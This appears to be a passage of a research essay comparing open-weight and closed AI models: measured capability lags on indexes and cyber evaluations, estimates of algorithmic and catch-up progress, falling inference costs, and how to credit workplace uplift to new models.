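Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for catching up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

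The choice of rule can greatly change the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But a difference of two points is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. If the generous rule treats Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with the GPT-5.2 models, the best of which scored 154.2, then its lag is measured from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and is only two and a half months.

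The generous rule also makes the measured lag depend on the quality of the data. With fewer benchmark results, the scores would be less certain, more pairs of models would count as level, and the estimated lag would shrink even if the models stayed the same. Six months is therefore the better central estimate on this index.

The change from 7 points to 8 is also weak evidence of a trend, because the two analyses used different editions of the index. o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 edition but less than 3 points below it in the May 2026 edition, though neither model had changed.

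### Lags in cyber security and furniture assembly

Lags for particular skills are mostly a little longer than Epoch AI's four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two results from autumn 2026. On its cyber index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On a visual reasoning test that uses photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. The furniture test has only 60 photos from three builds, but models' scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 percentage points, so a moderate lag can mean a very large difference in ability.

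In July 2026, AISI estimated that frontier cyber skills take four to seven months to spread, based on two kinds of test. The first kind is short tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. The second kind is longer attacks on simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

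AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. If models stall because they can't keep a long plan going, open-weight models could also be further behind on long tasks in other fields. A separate Lyptus Research study of 291 cyber tasks put open-weight models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

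The most recent government evaluation is of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), last updated in August, places the model ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the frontier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

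On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes don't convert these results into months, and they base their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 only on ExploitBench.

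### Public and private benchmarks

Open-weight models trail closed models by less on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, than on private ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. If the private figure is right, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. The comparison measured the time from when a closed model first passed a score threshold to when an open-weight model passed the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points.

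CAISI (2026) found an even larger difference for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with models released two months before it. On CAISI's own benchmarks, two of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months before it. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

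On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

One explanation for the difference between public and private tests is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public ones. They may fail to remove test questions from their training data, or train their models on very similar tasks. Closed laboratories can do this too, but they have more paying business customers to please and may care less about benchmark scores.

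Poor hosting probably lowers Chinese models' scores on private tests sometimes, but it can't explain CAISI's results. People who run private tests often rent the open-weight model from another company instead of using the developer's own service, so that their questions stay secret, and that company's set-up may have faults. CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing the developers' published scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

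CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the difficulty of the test matters as well as its secrecy:

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | public | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
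| ExploitBench (cyber) | public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| PortBench (programming) | private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 is far behind both American models on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, and also on the two cyber tests, even though these are public. It matches them only in mathematics and science, where all three models score so close to the maximum that no test could show much of a gap. GLM-5.2's low cyber scores may still partly reflect less training towards those tests, since Z.ai published no cyber scores and so had less reason to work on them.

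Some private benchmarks probably overstate the gap. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and evaluators must send ARC-AGI puzzles through companies' APIs to test closed models. If closed models gained from this exposure, they passed some thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. Training towards known tests still seems the main explanation, because it fits both the general pattern and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. But it is more likely that eight to ten months is too high than that four to six months is right.

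### Is the gap closing?

After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 lagged the US frontier on two broader indexes, finding a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI, where its preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

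If past trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but stay about six months behind on ECI. scaling01 prefers ECI because 58% of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short programming problems, which developers can train their models for. ECI accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest mathematics. However, Kimi K3's ECI score was an early estimate from a handful of benchmarks, some of which Moonshot ran.

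All these lags measure how old the matching frontier model is, not how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 also estimated the time to catch up, using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. If their trends continue, Moonshot and Z.ai will reach its estimated ECI score of 161 after about nine months, and Chinese models as a whole will reach it after eleven. Chinese models could therefore be five months behind by one measure and still need nine or more to match the leader, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

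The most optimistic view of open-weight models comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each era.

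That is a bold conclusion to draw from only three eras, and it depends on which model the time is measured from. A drop from 8.5 months to six is 29%, much less than half. Cloutier and colleagues also chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their current set, yet they say they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

Closed laboratories have also sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with a frontier release every 120 days in the reasoning era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first model of the reasoning era, long enough for about two frontier releases. They matched the first model of the agentic era sooner, in 4.8 months, but that was long enough for about three.

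Others think the gap has been growing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found something similar on WeirdML in 2025, where open-weight models caught up with R1 but made no further progress. SCSP also interpreted ECI as showing that the best Chinese model fell further behind during 2025.

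The choice of starting date explains part of this disagreement. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A chart that starts with V3 shows the lag shrinking, while one that starts with R1, released less than a month later, can show it growing.

The remaining evidence fits a fairly steady lag. CAISI says American frontier models tend to lead Chinese ones by about eight months. On its cyber chart, models from both countries have improved since 2025, with the Chinese models always behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest evidence for a narrowing gap is AISI's finding that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind in cyber skills, compared with four to seven months for the 2026 models. But AISI says its results don't predict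 whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is also within AISI's range for the 2026 models, at the top end.

Measuring by release dates may also understate the lead. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release and more than three months before the public got Claude Fable 5. If American laboratories hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the gap between the models they have built is larger than these lags suggest. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer delays explain the recent speed-up, because OpenAI had already held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training it.

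### Bounded and unbounded measures

Even with perfect data, one measure can show a gap closing while another shows it growing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on training each year with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the second developer's effective compute still grows, but more slowly. Let it grow by a factor of $a$ a year from a starting value $C_0$, and let the frontier developer's grow by a larger factor $b$. If $P(C)$ is the performance that effective compute $C$ buys, the gap closes in the long run when

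$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

They prove that the gap between the two developers closes on any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows. For example, a percentage score can't exceed 100%, so both developers end up close to the same ceiling. Without an upper limit, and assuming reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow. If performance grows like $\log C$, the gap is $t(\log b - \log a)$, which increases every year. If it grows like $\log\log C$, the gap approaches a constant.

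We can measure the same model in both ways. If any single mistake ruins a task, a model with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. It completes tasks of about $0.69/\epsilon$ steps half the time. In this invented example, both models start with an error rate of 2%. Each year, the frontier model's rate falls by three quarters and the other model's rate halves.

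| Year | 50-step task: frontier | 50-step task: fixed budget | Length completed half the time: frontier | Length completed half the time: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 34 steps | 34 steps |
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| 2 | 94% | 78% | 554 steps | 138 steps |
| 4 | 99.6% | 94% | about 8,900 steps | 554 steps |
| 6 | almost 100% | 98% | about 142,000 steps | about 2,200 steps |

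The gap on the 50-step task rises to 17 percentage points and then almost disappears, but the gap in task length keeps growing. An engineer who checks the model's work every 50 steps will eventually see no reason to pay for the frontier model, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible task will always prefer it. Fogelson and colleagues cite chess as a case where the gap has closed in practice, because a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion even though the best engines keep improving.

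Stretching or squeezing a benchmark's scale can change the score gap between two models, but not the time lag, because each model still passes a given level on the same date. In the table, the fixed-budget model reaches the frontier's year-1 level in year 2 and its year-2 level in year 4. Its lag doubles from one year to two, even as the gap on the 50-step task starts to shrink. So followers can get closer to the frontier in benchmark score while falling further behind in time.

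The theorems are about the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that frontier models may pull ahead before any convergence. The theorems also assume that everyone benefits from better algorithms, but laboratories may keep theirs secret. Chinese laboratories don't have fixed budgets, so the argument applies better to small developers, whose spending can't keep growing as fast as spending at the frontier.

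### Home computers and cheaper models

Capabilities take longer to reach models that people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Epoch AI's 2026 scores give a rough check on the lag. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That was still below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, so the lag was at least ten months. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. But Epoch AI scored the version on Alibaba's servers, and compressing a model this much can make it somewhat worse.

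A laboratory's own cheaper models usually catch up with its flagship much sooner. These pairs come from Epoch AI's table of May 2026:

| Flagship | ECI | Cheaper model | ECI | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | 7.3 |

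Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each scored 0.3 points below their company's flagship, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.4 mini was still 1.3 points short after seven months, but o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, scored only 0.4 points lower than o3. A customer who waits three to five months can often get a flagship's overall score from the same company's cheaper model, though perhaps not its performance on every task.

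## How much of measured software progress is catching up?

Each year, developers need less compute to train a model to a given level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, partly because researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities. Frontier progress is how much the best model would improve in a year if nobody increased training compute. Catch-up progress is how much less compute it takes, a year later, to reach a level that a model has already reached. Some researchers prefer the term "software progress" because the gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

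### Why catch-up can outrun the frontier

In this invented example, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and the largest run anyone can afford uses 100 units. Over a year, researchers find methods that add 2 points at every scale. They also learn to distil last year's best model.

| Training compute | Last year | New methods only | New methods and distillation |
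|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 47 | 49 | 60 |
| 63 units | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 units | 60 | 62 | 62 |

The best score rises only from 60 to 62. New methods alone cut the compute needed to score 60 from 100 units to 63, a factor of 1.6. With distillation, it falls to 5 units, a factor of 20, but the best score stays at 62 because the student learns from a model that scored 60.

The factor of 20 also depends on leaving out the 100 units that went into the teacher. Anson Ho makes both points in Epoch AI's newsletter. His real example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and was trained with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation may sometimes help at the frontier too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

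### Where 3, 6 and 60 come from

Ho led two of the best-known estimates, published in 2024 and 2025. The table compares them with a third, from a December 2025 analysis of models released since 2023.

| Method | Times less compute each year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| 2025 paper, distilled models left out | 6 | 1–50 |
| 2025 paper, distilled models included | 5 | 2–40 |
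| 2025 paper, cheapest model at each level | 10 | 2–400 |
| December 2025 analysis, median level | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| December 2025 analysis, weighted average | 57 | 2–30,000 |

The range for the 2024 paper is a 95% confidence interval, while the ranges in the last three rows show how much the result varies with the level of ability chosen.

The 2024 paper covered models from 2012 to 2023. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, the paper judged models by how well they predict text, so it would have missed most of the gain from training data aimed at useful tasks. The paper also assumed that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

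For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related a model's capability $C$ to its training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

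$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This fit puts frontier progress at about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved. (GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.) It also puts catch-up progress at 6 times a year, meaning that the compute needed for an old score falls to a sixth each year. When $k$ is lower, extra compute improves models less, so the same frontier progress reduces that compute requirement by more. A gain of 0.3 units is equivalent to 4.5 times the compute at $k = 0.20$, the value for Llama 2, and to 12 times at $k = 0.12$, the value for Llama 3.1. A large fall in the compute needed for an old score can therefore partly reflect poor returns to compute.

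Including distilled models barely changed the result. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because the calculation follows the most capable models, where distillation should matter least, and developers often don't say whether they distilled a model.

The other approach is to pick a level of ability, find each successive model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through them. It needs no formula for how compute affects capability. Ho and colleagues did this as a check and considered it less reliable. The December 2025 analysis used it as the main method, with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It included distilled models because it was meant to measure catch-up, and laboratories will normally use existing models to train new ones.

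### Criticism of the fastest estimate

Always choosing the model that used the least training compute makes the result sensitive to errors, since a model whose compute is underestimated will set the trend. The choice of starting point can also distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million.

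A critic of the December analysis suspected that its results depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look like a breakthrough. The author reran the analysis without the two models and got 16 and 44 times instead of 16 and 57. The critic conceded the point, though a drop from 57 to 44 is large for the removal of two models.

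The critic also thought the method was unreliable because its results ranged from 2 to 30,000. The author agreed that no single figure deserves much trust, but replied that even the low results were mostly above the 3 times a year he had previously believed. His overall estimate was 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He accepted that newer models may score higher because their developers trained them for the benchmarks or because they had already seen some of the questions.

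They disagreed more about reasoning models, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they do more work on each question. In the author's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about 11 times less compute to train. But it generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, which cost about $38 to run, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Reasoning doesn't explain all of the saving in training compute, since the two base models were also close in ability. The author thinks running costs are usually too small to matter when the concern is misuse. The critic replied that they do matter for the hardest tasks people now pay models to do.

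The author and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after training that used an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The author expected a model to reach 65 within a year with 20 times less training compute, and the critic expected about 13 times less. The critic also warned that the test would probably overstate real catch-up. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so the forecasts are hard to score.

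### Better data, and methods that need scale

Ho's best guess is that software progress, including training after pretraining, is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x. Ho also finds such numbers suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, and their designs don't look different enough for that.

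He thinks much of the difference comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and companies spend billions of dollars on this data. When a stronger model writes the synthetic text, the gain is similar to that from distillation, because the compute count again leaves out the stronger model's compute.

His other explanation is that some methods bring larger efficiency gains when developers use more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. They estimated a total efficiency gain of over 20,000 times at $10^{23}$ operations, nearly all from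 the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data.

So a laboratory can appear to make progress without inventing anything. If it adopts a method that makes training 5 times as efficient at its present scale and 50 times as efficient at a scale it reaches some years later, a standard estimate may record a further tenfold improvement in software. But the evidence for this comes from small experiments. The LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, so the figure for $10^{23}$ extrapolates by a factor of more than a million. Scale-dependent methods also don't easily explain why models improved in 2025, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is a more natural explanation.

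A developer with a small budget gains little from a method that helps only in huge training runs, but can gain a lot from better data or a stronger teacher model.

Nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, suggests how large the gains from catch-up are at small scale. It cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or just under 2 times a year. Even if this split is wrong, the full saving is only about 2.5 times a year, far below 16 times a year.

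The essay also questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that software progress is about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers might report a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who also counts all the new chips as growth in compute is counting the same improvement twice.

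### What the best model and the cheapest model owe to compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures progress separately for the best models and for the models that reach a fixed level of performance with the least compute. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. For each model, it estimates how much of the score came from compute, techniques shared across the field, the developer's own techniques, and factors specific to that model.

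The table shows changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the score and its shortfall from 100%. The best model's score rose from 30.2% (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (GPT-4.5). The cheapest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was initially Google's Flan-UL2, at 16.6%, and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 18.0%.

| Source of the change | Best model | Cheapest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
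| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared techniques | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than all of the gain. At the 15% level, better techniques made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Shared techniques alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3 to 4 a year.

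The frontier result probably overstates compute's contribution. The paper puts GPT-4.5's training at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, based on an outside estimate, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have likely passed $10^{26}$. An overestimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient in the fourth row. If the true figure were $2 \times 10^{26}$, compute would contribute about +1.9, or three-quarters of the gain. When Mertens and colleagues excluded the models whose figures came from that outside source, compute remained the main cause.

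The "developer's own techniques" include good datasets and teacher models, so some of the gain for small models may come from distillation. Microsoft has one of the largest advantages: small developers would need 60 times as much compute to get the same results. It also makes the Phi models, which Ho cites as an example of what synthetic data can do.

The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, one of the largest software advances of the period. Adding ten of them lowered the estimated share of frontier progress that came from compute, though compute still contributed most.

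*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks whether later models stayed within those limits. The limits held up well on four of six tests, but in mathematics the highest scores kept rising. This suggests that frontier progress at fixed pretraining compute is uneven, and fastest where developers have put a lot of work into reasoning.

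### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Prices give another view of catch-up, since customers care about what an answer costs rather than how much compute went into training. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from MIT FutureTech, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. For open models alone, after adjusting for falling hardware prices, the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

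Prices per token fall much faster. The December 2025 analysis found that the price per token for a fixed index score fell by a median factor of 37 a year, and OpenAI has called a factor of 40 a reasonable estimate. The cost of running a whole benchmark is a better measure, because it includes how many tokens a model uses, and newer models often use more.

Using the newest model can become more expensive even as old abilities get cheaper. Qwen3-30B-A3B cost about 11 times as much to run on the index as the older model it beat. At the software company described earlier, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose about tenfold in nine months.

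*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3-fold yearly fall in running costs to distillation. A commenter objected that inventing distillation should make small models better only once, after which small and large models would improve at the same rate. The author replied that a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student. A student might need 100 billion parameters to reach some score with one teacher, but only 40 billion with a newer one. That seems right, so these savings depend on the best models continuing to improve. If they stopped, students would soon have learned what they could from them, and prices would have to fall for other reasons.

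### Forecasting the frontier from falling costs

A fast fall in the cost of old abilities is good evidence about who will soon be able to afford them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, uses a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for this fall to argue that any limit on training compute would have to keep dropping. Catch-up is the right measure for that argument because copying an older model's abilities doesn't make a new model less dangerous.

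Forecasters can't use the same range to predict how fast the best model will improve. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying that by a catch-up rate of 60 gives 300 times more effective compute each year, while a rate of 3 gives 15 times more. With Ho and colleagues' value of $k$, the best model should then improve by 0.96 units a year at the higher rate and 0.45 at the lower.

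On their index, the best models have improved by about 0.69 units a year since April 2024, up from 0.35 before. Fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for 0.27 units of that. The other 0.42 would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 12 each year, which is close to Ho's guess of 10 and not far below the median catch-up rate of 16. So frontier software progress may also have been fast. But the period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which also use more compute to answer each question. Ho cites a separate estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 times on GPQA and MATH. A forecaster shouldn't assume another change of that size every year.

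Frontier progress also might not continue at this rate if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, with compute fixed, the best models would eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. Catch-up could continue for a while as developers moved existing abilities into smaller models.

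This uncertainty strongly affects forecasts of AI systems speeding up their own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, the acceleration requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do each task with less compute, and fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. The acceleration happened in 49% of all his simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

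Falling costs for tasks that AI can already do are direct evidence about the efficiency half of this model, but not about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. If much of the savings comes from distilling ever larger teacher models, even efficiency gains could slow once compute stops growing.

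## How much of a gain at work can be credited to the newest model?

Whether AI will speed up its own development depends partly on how much each new model adds to the output of the people who build the next one. A company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs a similar estimate for its own staff. One way to measure the gain is to give some staff the new model and others the old one on the same day, and compare what they produce. This comparison misses part of the new model's effect, because the new model also leads teams to write tests and documents and learn new habits that help people using the old model too.

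Researchers use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI increases a person's or team's output compared with a stated alternative. Many disagreements about uplift arise because people use different alternatives for the comparison.

### Dividing a gain between model and workflow

In this invented example, a team's output without AI is 1. When a new model launches, the team is producing 1.5 with the old one. Six months later it has reorganised its work around the new model and produces 2.2. If it goes back to the old model for a day, keeping the changed workflow, it produces 1.8. The whole change then splits into two factors:

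$$\frac{2.2}{1.5} = \frac{1.8}{1.5}\times\frac{2.2}{1.8}, \qquad 1.47 \approx 1.20 \times 1.22$$

The same-day ratio is 1.22, and the workflow's share is 1.20. If the team changed its workflow only because of the new model, the full 1.47 should be credited to the model.

But some of those changes would have come anyway, because the team was still learning to use the old model. Crediting all of them to the new one overstates its effect. The team's output should be compared with what it would be producing by now if the new model had never come out, which nobody can observe directly.

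| Output after six months if the new model had never come out | Credit to the new model |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (no workflow change) | 1.47 |
| 1.65 (half the gain from workflow) | 1.33 |
| 1.8 (all of it) | 1.22 |
| 1.9 (a workflow better suited to the old model) | 1.16 |

The result in the last row is possible because a team that kept the old model might have built its tests and instructions around that model's weaknesses, so even 1.22 isn't a firm lower limit.

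The ratio also depends on the date of the test. If the new model gives only 1.7 on launch day, before anyone has learned what to do with it, the same-day ratio is 1.13.

A company could estimate how much of a gain comes from the new model by giving it to some teams at launch and to others six months later. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who run trials of AI's effect on human performance. One expert pointed out that companies often roll out products in phases anyway, so such an experiment need not cost much. But the waiting teams would have to avoid picking up the other teams' methods, and colleagues normally share what works.

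### METR's three measures of uplift

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks easier, and a single number for output doesn't capture this. METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements, therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people can do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, allowing for the change in tasks.

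In Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the definitions use the time $t_j$ that task $j$ takes and the number $x_j$ of such tasks a person does, with 0 for before AI and 1 for after:

$$U_{\text{old}}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad U_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}, \qquad U_{\text{old}} \le U_{\text{value}} \le U_{\text{new}}$$

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she completes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, so she completes eight pull requests and still four documents.

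With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, so she could keep the same mix and do a third more of everything. She will choose a different mix only if it is worth more, so the value of her work must rise by at least a third. Without AI, her new tasks would take 12 hours, so she could do only two-thirds of them in a day. She could have chosen that mix before AI but preferred another, so her old work was worth at least two-thirds as much as her new work. The value of her work therefore can't have risen by more than half.

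The exact gain depends on how well pull requests can replace documents. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%. METR also works through a case in which a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one:

| Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
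| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose sensibly. METR warns that the order can reverse, for instance if people use AI where it slows them down, or use it because they expect the practice to help them later.

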